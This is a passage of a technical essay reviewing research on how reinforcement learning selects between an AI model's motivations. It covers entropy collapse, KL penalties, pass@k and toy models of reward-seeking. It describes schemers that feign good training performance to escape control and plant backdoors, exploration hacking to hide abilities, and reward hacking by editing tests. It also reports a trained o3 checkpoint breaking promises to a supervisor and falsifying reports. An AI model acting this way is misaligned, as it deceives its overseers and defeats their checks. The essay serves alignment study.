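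This problem differs from measurement noise, which shrinks with repetition. Those 8.2 million responses would determine A's average reward to within about 0.0002 but contain no information about B's. Even a trainer who could compute the policy gradient exactly would find a slope of only $10^{-11}$ for a reward gap of 0.01. A larger sample helps only by making B more likely to appear, and it takes about $3/p$ responses to have a 95% chance of seeing B at least once. Changing the policy's behaviour can help far more. If a different prompt raises B's share to one in a hundred, the slope becomes about ten million times steeper.

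B's probability can also change when B isn't sampled. Responses share parameters, so updates on other responses can affect B, and making sampled failures less likely makes everything else more likely. Neither effect depends on the reward B would have received, so neither selects for B.

### Reward that an agent has never tried to get

Alex Turner (TurnTrout) cites limited exploration to argue that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will not necessarily pursue reward. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* records his dispute with gwern, who holds that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

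Turner argues that in policy-gradient training, reward strengthens the computations that preceded it. Suppose a robot earns reward when it puts litter in a bin. If it was attending to litter at the time, training strengthens its habits of finding and binning litter. Pressing the button that delivers reward might earn it more, but training can't reinforce that until the robot has done it. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy assume much fuller exploration, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. A more intelligent robot may not press the button either. If it already cares about litter, it could foresee that pressing the button would change what it cares about, and avoid the button for that reason.

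Critics reply that a capable model can work out how the scoring operates and infer that an action it has never tried would score well, so it doesn't have to stumble on that action first. Choosing whatever seems likely to score well then earns more reward than trying to complete the task wherever the two differ. Model B chooses this way when it meets an unfamiliar wrong test.

Training has to sample the reasoning that leads to exploits, but not each exploit itself. Turner originally doubted that an agent early in training would have any thoughts about reward to reinforce. Language models, however, are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now accepts that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he first thought, though he still expects ordinary training not to produce a model that mainly pursues reward for its own sake.

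Limited exploration also protects a motivation to complete the task only as long as, among the behaviours the model tries, the ones that complete the task are the ones that get rewarded. Turner's argument is therefore most convincing for tampering with the reward signal, which a model may never try in training. Limited exploration offers much less protection against passing incorrect tests, which a model may do from the start.

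### Entropy collapse

A policy also tends to explore less as training proceeds. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured this with the policy's entropy, its average uncertainty about the next token:

$$\mathcal{H} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big].$$

They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems, without a KL penalty. Over runs of 2,400 gradient steps, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 steps. By step 800 the figures were 94% and 93%. Validation performance $R$ closely followed

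$$R = -a\,e^{\mathcal{H}} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. When entropy reaches zero, the formula predicts a ceiling of $b - a$. The relationship held for runs without measures to preserve entropy, so it is not a general limit on reinforcement learning.

Entropy falls because training mostly reinforces what the policy already tends to write. Cui and colleagues show that reinforcing a likely token lowers entropy, while reinforcing a rare one raises it. The two-motivation model has the same property. If $H$ is the entropy of the choice between A and B, then

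$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p).$$

A step towards B raises entropy while B is the rarer motivation ($z$ is negative) and lowers it once B has passed 50%. Likely successes are sampled more often than rare ones, so their effect dominates. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise finds that entropy collapse is mainly caused by tokens with positive advantages.

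Once responses have become alike, training can no longer compare the motivations behind them, and groups of responses with equal scores contribute nothing. The effects of chance early in training can then become permanent. Suppose motivations A and B start out equally common and earn the same reward, but random steps reduce B's share to one in a million. If the developers then add prompts that give B an advantage of 0.01, detecting it takes 2.5 billion responses, compared with 10,000 if the two were still equally common.

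Token entropy is an imperfect guide to whether exploration has become limited. An entropy of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, the same as a choice among about 22,000 equally likely responses. But all of those responses might still come from the same motivation.

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reviews a finding that sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, delays entropy collapse but does not prevent it. Cui and colleagues instead restrict updates on the tokens that lower entropy most. *Recipe*, a documentation page for the training library verl, reports that one version of this method gave a 32-billion-parameter model an average benchmark score of 52.2, compared with 45.8 for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO was only 2.0 points.

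Collapse can also affect whole strategies for solving a problem. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) assigns two responses to the same strategy if reinforcing one also reinforces the other and both react similarly to updates on other responses. On a set of mathematics problems, these groups largely matched recognisably different solution methods. Huang and colleagues argue that training concentrates on a single strategy until accuracy fails. They saw accuracy drop abruptly late in training in two model families under five training recipes, including one with a KL penalty. Cui and colleagues saw performance level off instead, so low entropy does not always make accuracy crash.

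Huang and colleagues propose changing what the policy tries. Another model writes short prompts that suggest different solution methods, and an added term in the objective stops any one method from dominating. This improved results over strong baselines by up to 13.4 percentage points. The same technique might keep a rare motivation, good or bad, in the sample, but they tested it only on solution methods.

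### How far a KL penalty lets a motivation spread

Even when B does appear, a KL penalty limits how common it can become, and the limit follows from the form of the best policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives that policy for a single prompt by adding to the penalised objective a multiplier $\lambda$, which keeps the probabilities summing to one, and setting the derivative for each response to zero:

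$$r(y) - \beta\Big(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\Big) + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes. If every response from B earns $\Delta$ more than every response from A, with no other differences in reward, the odds of B become

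$$\frac{\pi^*(B)}{\pi^*(A)} = e^{\Delta/\beta}\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}.$$

With a gap of 0.01 and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds grow by a factor of 1.105, however long training lasts. The table gives the final share of B for the same gap and various penalties.

| β | Factor on the odds | Starting from 50% | Starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
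| 0.04 | 1.28 | 56.2% | 0.13% |
| 0.01 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 0.001 | 22,026 | over 99.99% | 95.7% |

The KL penalty applies to responses, though, and only indirectly to motivations, so it restrains a motivation least when that motivation rarely affects what the model writes. In the coding example, the gap of 0.01 is an average over 100 prompts, and B gains half a point on only 2 of them. If A and B write the same text on the other 98, switching between them incurs no penalty on those prompts. The relevant gap is then 0.5, and the odds grow by a factor of $e^{5}$, or 148. The factor of 1.105 would apply if a single switch set the motivation for every prompt and the motivation always showed in the text, for instance because the model's reasoning discussed the grader each time.

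Other training choices change the limit. Dividing rewards by a standard deviation of 0.5, as GRPO does when half the responses pass, doubles the gap and raises the factor from 1.105 to 1.22. Each time developers replace the reference model with the current policy, the limit starts again from that policy. Ten complete rounds of training at $\beta = 0.1$, each multiplying the odds by 1.105, would multiply them by 2.7 in total.

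A penalty that offsets a small reward gap may do little against a large one. Huang and colleagues prove that once $\Delta/\beta$ is large enough, the best policy puts almost all its probability on one strategy. If two options start out equally common, one reaches a 99% share when the ratio is about 4.6, which means a reward gap of 0.46 at $\beta = 0.1$. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the objective of maximising expected reward, which the penalty only counteracts. A very weak penalty may not preserve variety even among correct answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if a network cannot represent the ideal mixture of all valid responses, it can raise its reward more easily by concentrating on a few.

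Many experiments on reasoning now have no penalty. Cui and colleagues set its coefficient to zero by default, as do several of the studies below. This fits Lambert's report that the penalty has become less common. Practice still varies, since Huang and colleagues tested GRPO both with and without the penalty.

### RL's Razor

Even without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning tends to stay closer to the starting model than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on mathematics, science questions and tool use with a 3-billion-parameter language model, and on a simulated robot task with another model. They trained dozens of versions with different settings. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. Among models that performed similarly on the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning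 kept more of their earlier abilities.

The KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-classification task and 71% in the language-model experiments.

The change seems to stay small because of on-policy sampling, in which the model learns from its own current responses. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a simplified algorithm that reinforces correct responses and ignores wrong ones. It behaved like GRPO, while a method that learned from both good and bad examples written by other models behaved like supervised fine-tuning. In the toy task, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Lambert relates the contrast to the direction of the divergence. Supervised training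 pushes a model to cover everything in the examples, whereas reinforcement learning reweights responses the model already produces.

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theorem for pass-or-fail rewards. Under certain regularity conditions, policy gradient converges to the policy closest to the start, in KL divergence, among all representable policies that always pass. If the model can represent every distribution, that policy is simply the starting policy with its failures removed:

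$$\pi^\dagger(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,r(y).$$

The odds of B therefore change by the ratio of the two pass rates. If B passes 50.5% of the time and A 49.5%, the odds grow by a factor of only 1.02, because the gap disappears once both motivations always pass. On a prompt with a wrong test that only B can pass, B's share rises to 100%. In this ideal case, a rare motivation stays rare wherever the common one succeeds equally often, and training selects it only where it is needed to pass.

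Real runs probably depart from this ideal. Under Rad and colleagues' equations for GRPO, the more common of two equally rewarded modes displaces the other. Entropy collapse also narrows the policy more than success requires. If half of the starting model's responses pass, the nearest policy that always passes has a KL divergence of 0.69 from the starting model. A policy that always writes the same passing response, which had a one-in-a-million probability under the starting model, has a divergence of 13.8. The experiments show that reinforcement learning moves the model less than ordinary supervised training does, but not that it moves the model as little as possible.

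A model's motivations can change even if the KL divergence is small. If two policies with different motivations respond identically to 98% of prompts and their divergence is 5 on the rest, switching completely from one to the other produces an average divergence of only 0.1.

### Whether training goes beyond the base model

If reinforcement learning mostly reweights existing responses, the base model may limit what it can achieve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ responses is correct. For a problem with success probability $q$, the chance is

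$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

Yue and colleagues compared base and trained models from several families on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained counterpart by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. The base models also already gave reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training makes models find existing solutions more reliably but reduces the range of problems they can solve.

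Lucky guesses could inflate a base model's score over many attempts. To check this, the researchers read each model's correct answers to the problems it solved less than 5% of the time in one school-mathematics dataset. The base model solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with valid reasoning at least once. The trained model also solved 25, 23 of them with valid reasoning at least once. Guessing therefore doesn't seem to explain the result, at least on that dataset.

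An invented example shows how average accuracy can rise while coverage falls. A base model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time. Average accuracy with one attempt rises from 26% to 45%, but the chance of solving the harder problem within 256 attempts falls from 99% to 23%.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that such losses can hide real gains. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 passes through the data, with eight responses per problem and no KL penalty. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable. Between the fifth and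 the last pass, average accuracy on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to which problems training updates on. A problem with one success in eight attempts is almost certain to be solved within 256, so further updates can barely improve its pass@256, but they still make the policy narrower. When the researchers updated only on problems where all eight responses had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. These updates can only lower the probability of the sampled failures, which leaves more probability for responses the model has not tried. Their full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, concentrates on problems with few successes and gives less weight to positive rewards.

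| Benchmark | Model | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Base | 64.5% | 96.2% |
| MATH-500 | GRPO | 77.5% | 93.0% |
| MATH-500 | Boundary Gating | 75.6% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2025 | GRPO | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Boundary Gating | 9.9% | 63.3% |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the method's lead over the base model there is three problems. A model can also fail 256 times on a problem that it can occasionally solve. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, it has a 77% chance of failing all 256. Training may therefore have made rare successes common on some of the newly solvable problems, which is close to what Yue and colleagues describe.

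Longer training may also expand the range of problems a model can solve. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* says that the company's earlier method, Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), did this by adding more training steps, but that after thousands of steps the gains diminished and performance stagnated or began to decline.

Studies of model internals give mixed evidence on whether training adds new capabilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal features whose measured link to reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end, and interprets them as new capabilities. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changed a model's final outputs without reshaping its internal representations of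 arithmetic errors. The two studies examined different things, so both could be right.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. A multi-step solution works only if every step succeeds, so its probability falls exponentially with the number of steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 60% of the time, the whole solution succeeds 0.6% of the time. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the whole solution succeeds 35% of the time. The model can then solve problems that were practically out of reach, using only skills it already had. However, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Foster and colleagues that in many cases reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already gives enough probability to the desired responses.

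### What the base model's limits mean for motivations

None of these studies measured motivations, and limits on which problems a model can learn to solve may only weakly limit which motives it can learn. Acting to please a grader often takes no skills beyond those the task requires. If B drives one response in a thousand, Yue and colleagues would easily count that behaviour as already present in the base model, and they say training is good at making such behaviour common. Their conclusion would rule out B only if the base model almost never acted on it.

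B could also benefit from the way the probabilities of its steps multiply. Suppose acting on B requires the model to think about the grader, infer what it will accept and choose the response on that basis. If each step happens 10% of the time when the previous one has, B drives one response in a thousand. If other tasks separately reward each of these habits and raise each rate to 50%, B drives one response in eight before training has compared it directly with A.

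## Whether small differences in motivation are easier or harder to select

Once a policy acts on both motivations often enough to compare them, the size of the reward gap determines how much training it takes to favour one. Supervised training has no reward gap; the nearest equivalent is the difference in how well each motivation predicts the training text. A fair comparison between supervised training and reinforcement learning would use the same two motivations and the same number of examples, and test which method more reliably puts more weight on the motivation its own signal favours.

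In the coding example, suppose programmers write demonstrations for the same prompts and, when a test is wrong, say so half the time, like Model A, instead of one time in twenty, like Model B. An average demonstration then carries about 0.024 bits of evidence for A, over 300 times as much as a pass-or-fail score carries about a gap of 0.01. All of that evidence comes from the few demonstrations that involve a wrong test, and if fewer than about one in 17,000 did, the scores would carry more. These figures describe what an ideal learner could extract, and gradient descent may use much less of the evidence from either method.

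### The cost of a schemer's extra reasoning

Some of Carlsmith's arguments depend on gaps far smaller than 0.01. They concern schemers, models that perform well in training to gain power later. A schemer has more to think about than a model that only wants reward. It has to work out that doing well in training will serve its long-term goal, and it has to keep checking whether it has a real chance to escape human control or is facing a trap. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, for instance by hiding backdoors in code, it needs cover stories that hold up under scrutiny. Carlsmith expects this optional sabotage to add substantially to the reasoning required.

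He roughly estimates that a schemer uses about 0.1% of its computation deciding to do well in training, assuming that a model can take at most 10,000 serial steps per input and that the decision takes at least ten. Schemers may have an advantage, because so many goals could lead to scheming that some of them are probably simpler to represent than the goal the developers intended. But he estimates that a simpler goal saves at most about 0.0001% of the parameters in a trillion-parameter model, and he finds it strange to expect that saving to outweigh the lost computation.

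Carlsmith calls this calculation initial and hazy. A model with memory could make the decision once and reuse it, and a model that reasons in parallel might lose little time. He gives less weight to a related argument that passion improves performance, so that someone who loves stacking bricks does it better than someone who does it only for the money.

He also points out that slack weakens all of these arguments. Differences this small could easily be "in the noise" compared with choices such as how much written reasoning a model is allowed or how early training stops. Suppose, for illustration, that doubling a model's computation raises its pass rate by 5 percentage points. Losing 0.1% of the computation then lowers the pass rate by about 0.007 percentage points. Detecting that gap takes about 190 million responses, even if scheming drives half of them, and the hypothetical run has 8.2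 million.

A schemer that has to reason in words is at a larger disadvantage. If it spends 100 tokens of a 10,000-token response on its plans, the same exchange rate gives a gap of about 0.0007, which takes about 1.9 million responses to detect. If sabotage causes one response in a thousand to fail when it would otherwise have passed, the gap is 0.001 and takes about 1 million responses to detect. Carlsmith suggests that developers could widen such gaps by putting models under time pressure, making them plan in readable text and setting traps that take effort to recognise, though these measures may also make the models less competitive.

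Noisy rewards weaken the speed argument only insofar as it depends on slower computation losing reward. Carlsmith also considers the possibility that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm, favours fast computation regardless of reward. If it does, that bias could matter more when reward doesn't determine which motivations training selects.

In summing up the report, Carlsmith suggests that selection can take few updates. Even if there were $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other goal, 100 updates that each halved the remaining possibilities would overcome the imbalance, and a run may have many millions of updates. Whether reinforcement learning supplies evidence at that rate depends on the gap in average score between the motivations. By the formula for pass-or-fail scores, a gap of 0.01 between equally common motivations supplies the 100 bits needed for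 those halvings in about 1.4 million responses, or 170 updates of the hypothetical run. A gap of 0.00007 takes about 27 billion responses.

### Reasons to expect reinforcement learning to miss small gaps

Scores carry little information about motivation, but most of the information in a text is also irrelevant to motivation. For example, a solution written by a programmer who had no grader to deceive is poor evidence about whether a model would deceive one.

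Policy-gradient updates are noisy, but the published measurements don't isolate the noise in the direction in parameter space that separates two motivations. Reinforcement learning could be noisier than supervised training overall but less noisy in that direction. The argument that noise makes small differences in motivation harder to select is stronger when the gap between the two motivations disappears before many updates can average the noise out.

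Rare alternatives are probably the most serious obstacle. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* gives an example. The researchers trained models on coding tasks and tracked the difference between the scores from a secure verifier and an insecure one that the models could exploit. In one run, this difference grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Across many training variations, models learned to exploit the insecure verifier very slowly or not at all unless a prompt explicitly told them to look for exploits.

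The role of the prompt shows that a behaviour's starting share can change a great deal without any change in the reward, which also suggests an objection. A capable model could also keep an alternative rare on purpose. Carlsmith calls this exploration hacking and argues that a model basically needs some form of it to hide an ability on tasks whose results developers can check.

### Reasons to expect it to find them

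In reinforcement learning, a model is trained on its own responses, so it can lose reward for behaviour that no demonstration contains. For example, a model that spends part of its reasoning planning an escape will sometimes run out of tokens before it finishes the task, and lose reward as a result. Training on a dataset of finished solutions would not directly discourage this planning. However, the reward usually depends only on the final output, so two motivations that lead to the same output earn the same reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training therefore leaves motivations more underspecified than actions.

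Small gaps can also add up across environments, meaning the separate kinds of task in a training run, when a motivation is general. Suppose the hypothetical run covers 1,000 environments equally. Training then has about 8,200 responses with which to select a habit specific to one environment, enough to resolve a gap of about 0.011 if the habit drives half of them. For a motivation that a single parameter controls everywhere, training can use all 8.2 million responses and resolve an average gap of 0.00035. So it could select a general motivation whose average advantage is about thirty times smaller than a local habit would need. The calculation fails if the motivation helps in some environments and hurts in others, or if learning in one environment barely affects behaviour in the rest.

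Longer reinforcement learning runs make even smaller differences in motivation detectable, though pre-training also involves a vast number of examples. Extra data may also have to overcome a preference for simple policies. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) argues that, at a given amount of data, training can favor a simpler policy with lower reward over the best policy. On this account, a model may keep a less rewarded motivation because the alternative is more complex, even if noise is not the problem.

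Consistent reward errors also create differences in reward between motivations. Cotra argues, for example, that rater mistakes favour a model that predicts the raters. But demonstrations contain consistent mistakes too, and supervised training teaches a model to copy them. Reinforcement learning also rewards a model for finding mistakes, even if no demonstrator has made them.

Supervised training seems more reliable when the difference between two motivations shows up in ordinary text. Reinforcement learning works better when the difference shows up only in the consequences of a model's own behaviour, provided that the difference recurs across many environments and the model sometimes acts on each motivation. If the difference uses as little as 0.1% of computation, reinforcement learning probably can't reliably select between the motivations in a run of this size.

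### The toy model in *Physics of RL*

*Physics of RL*, the post whose toy model supplied the slope $p(1-p)\Delta$, is about how a motivation spreads across many environments. In the full model, both motivations can also get better at earning reward. The post calls $p$ the reward-seeking propensity, and it calls the average rewards $s_B$ and $s_A$ the reward-seeking skill and the local skill. Their difference, $s_B - s_A$, is the skill gap. The local skill may not carry over to other tasks.

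One parameter controls each of these three quantities through the same S-shaped curve, with $z$ for the propensity and $z_B$ and $z_A$ for the skills. Following the average gradient in a single environment then gives

$$\dot z = p(1-p)(s_B - s_A),$$

$$\dot z_B = \alpha_B\,p\,s_B(1-s_B), \qquad \dot z_A = \alpha_A\,(1-p)\,s_A(1-s_A),$$

where a dot means the rate of change during training. The constants $\alpha_B$ and $\alpha_A$ are the learnabilities, which measure how quickly each skill improves with practice. Each skill also improves in proportion to the share of responses that use it, so a rare motivation gets little practice.

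Suppose reward-seeking starts at 1% of responses and succeeds 60% of the time, while the local approach succeeds 30% of the time and both learnabilities are 1. The propensity parameter $z$ rises at a rate of about 0.003, while the local skill parameter $z_A$ rises at about 0.21, about 70 times faster. The local skill therefore catches up before reward-seeking has spread. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with a skill advantage and the local skill improves slowly, or if it starts without one but its own skill improves fast enough to gain one.

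Several environments change the race because learning can transfer between them. Suppose each change in one environment produces a change $c$ times as large in every other. With $N$ identical environments, the parameter then moves

$$K = 1 + (N-1)c$$

times as fast. If reward-seeking transfers with $c = 0.1$ and local skills don't transfer at all, 1,000 environments speed up reward-seeking about a hundredfold. In the example above, $z$ then rises at a rate of about 0.30, faster than the local skill parameter.

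Adding environments always favours reward-seeking if the reward-seeking skill transfers better than the tendency to seek reward. If the two transfer about equally well, it does so only if there is also an initial skill gap or the skill improves very quickly.

The post's main prediction concerns the critical number of environments, the smallest number at which reward-seeking dominates after training. When reward-seeking transfers well and local skills hardly transfer, this number grows as the starting propensity falls, roughly along a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. A short calculation explains the relationship. Let reward-seeking and its skill both transfer with factor $K$, and let $u = Kp$. While $p$ is small,

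$$\dot u = u^2(s_B-s_A), \qquad \dot z_B = \alpha_B\,u\,s_B(1-s_B), \qquad \dot z_A = \alpha_A\,s_A(1-s_A).$$

The outcome depends on $K$ and $p$ only through their product at the start of training. If reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, $K$ must be ten times larger to produce the same outcome, which takes about ten times as many environments. For example, a model that needs 1,000 environments when the starting share is one in a thousand would need about 10,000 when it is one in ten thousand.

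The post also reports simulations of environments that differ from one another. Each environment is a point in an abstract space, transfer weakens with distance, and the learnabilities and starting values are drawn at random. The same qualitative pattern appeared in three arrangements of the space, with up to 10,000 environments, as long as reward-seeking had a skill advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills. The absolute numbers mean little, because the distances in each space were rescaled to make the critical numbers match at one point.

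The author cautions against taking the model's details too seriously. The model treats every response as either reward-seeking or not, reduces reward-seeking to a single number, adds up transfer linearly and trains on all environments at once. It also assumes that getting better at the task through the local approach, without thinking about reward, doesn't improve the reward-seeking approach. The author considers this unrealistic. Dropping the assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach, since it could benefit from everything learned through the local approach.

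The model in *Physics of RL* doesn't penalize reasoning about reward, although a penalty on long responses would discourage it. One commenter would like the model to include such a penalty. If reward-seeking only draws on skills specific to each environment, an AI might do better to improve those skills directly. But if reward-seeking works everywhere, learning it once could be easier than learning a separate skill for every environment. *Physics of RL* proposes testing its model on small language models with deliberately created skill gaps, and describes checking each assumption in an existing large run as hopeless.

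The equations describe average changes and leave out sampling noise, which matters little when the skill gap is large. With a starting share of one in a thousand, a batch of 8,192 pass-or-fail responses moves $z$ towards reward-seeking about 96% of the time if the skill gap is 0.3, but 52% of the time if it is 0.01. The predicted critical numbers are least reliable for the small differences in motivation that slack could protect.

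### Adding chance to the starting point

Another set of simulations, in the research group Geodesic's 2026 post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, includes sampling noise. The policy has three options, two of which earn the same high reward. When the policy follows the exact gradient, whichever of the two starts out more likely extends its lead over the other throughout training. When the policy learns from small samples and both start out equally likely, chance early in training determines which one it favors. Larger batches and a lower learning rate reduce the spread of outcomes.

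In a second version, honest work earns an average reward of 0.8 because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, while a hack always earns 1. If the hack starts out rare enough, the policy learns honest work first, then switches to the hack if training continues long enough. Sampling noise can undermine a good starting point as well as protect it, because some runs find the hack early from starting points where the exact gradient would still have led to honest work after the same number of steps.

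A third version replaces the options with an aligned and a misaligned motivation, which produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Runs that start with different mixtures of the two have identical reward curves, but only those that start with more of the aligned motivation behave well outside training. Because both motivations earn the same reward, this is a tie rather than slack, and the result follows from the assumptions. Geodesic says that none of these models proves that language models behave the same way.

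The post also suggests how a small gap could break such a tie. A scheming motivation has some chance of misbehaving, so it may be slightly worse than an honest one at producing the rewarded action. Training could then shift weight to the honest motivation, even if that motivation started with much less. This pressure disappears for a schemer that never misbehaves during training.

### Reward-seeking reasoning in trained models

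*Physics of RL* begins with an observation from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Appendix N.4 of the 2025 anti-scheming paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how reward-seeking reasoning emerged in o3 without anyone intending it, during reinforcement learning for capabilities and before any safety training.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracks such reasoning over that stretch of training. It uses "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story a task presents, such as hidden tests or a monitor. Metagaming became more common on both alignment tests and difficult engineering tasks. In one test, the share of responses with metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning does not explain the increase.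 The model also searched more often for a presumed grader.

In a test where the model could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, it considered more and more ideas about what the environment rewarded, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it began. Successful reward hacking also remained very rare across the training environments over the same period. Large reward gains from successful cheating are therefore unlikely to explain the increase in reasoning about reward, though smaller gains from anticipating hidden tests could have contributed.

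Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader change its behaviour. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader prefers one coding style and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite, while the other set reverses these preferences. If the model's style follows the grader in both copies, its beliefs about the grader are influencing its behaviour. A single set of documents could not show this, because the model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards.

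One experiment applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, with 36 fine-tuned versions of each, and measured coding style on 14 evaluations. The tendency to side with the grader rose between the early and late checkpoints, while preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short programming tasks but smaller and less certain on longer agentic ones.

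A second experiment made honesty conflict with success. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to complete the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often without any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewards completion. Most of the effect came from telling it that the grader rewards honesty. The effect was also much larger at the late checkpoint in a second honesty test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

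Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research had trained two models that learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. On one style preference, reward-hacking training raised the average shift towards the grader's choice from 33 to 86 percentage points in the first model, but only from 2 to 15 in the second. Redwood had independently judged that the training had a stronger effect on the first model.

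The o3 results come from one training run and mostly from short tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed more than the model's beliefs. However, Højmark and colleagues found that several other explanations, such as better recall of the documents or longer reasoning, didn't adequately explain the trend. The study didn't vary the size of a reward gap, so it cannot show how small a gap can produce this change.

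An Anthropic report cited by Højmark and colleagues offers some evidence that reasoning about graders earns reward. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. That fits a positive reward gap, though suppressing an internal feature can also damage the model in other ways.

### Why behaviour is weak evidence of motive

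Reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit its reward without giving it a general interest in reward. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight kinds of task in which unintended actions can score highly. Every model they tested exploited the scoring at non-negligible rates in most of the eight, and reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially raised those rates. A collection of separate habits could produce these results.

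A model's behaviour in other settings is better evidence, but it varies too. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reviews an Anthropic study in which models that learned to hack their reward also became more willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. When researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models, the models consistently hacked their reward, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and runs.

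The contrastive method of Højmark and colleagues comes closer to measuring motivation because it changes what a model believes and observes the effect. But it can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* describes other possible motivations, such as wanting developers to deploy the model whether or not it earns reward. Reading the model's reasoning doesn't resolve the ambiguity either. According to *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, nearly any question about reward prompts the model to speculate at length about what the questioner wants it to think, and the resulting text permits almost any interpretation.

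Safety training makes the evidence harder to interpret. In a test of whether o3 would falsify logs, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming fell from 54.9% of responses at the end of capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have acquired better motives, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

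### Whether less slack would be better

Carlsmith leans towards preferring less slack, because if scheming lowers a model's reward somewhat, training harder for reward works against schemers. He worries more that training may produce a schemer's goal by chance early on and then fail to remove it.

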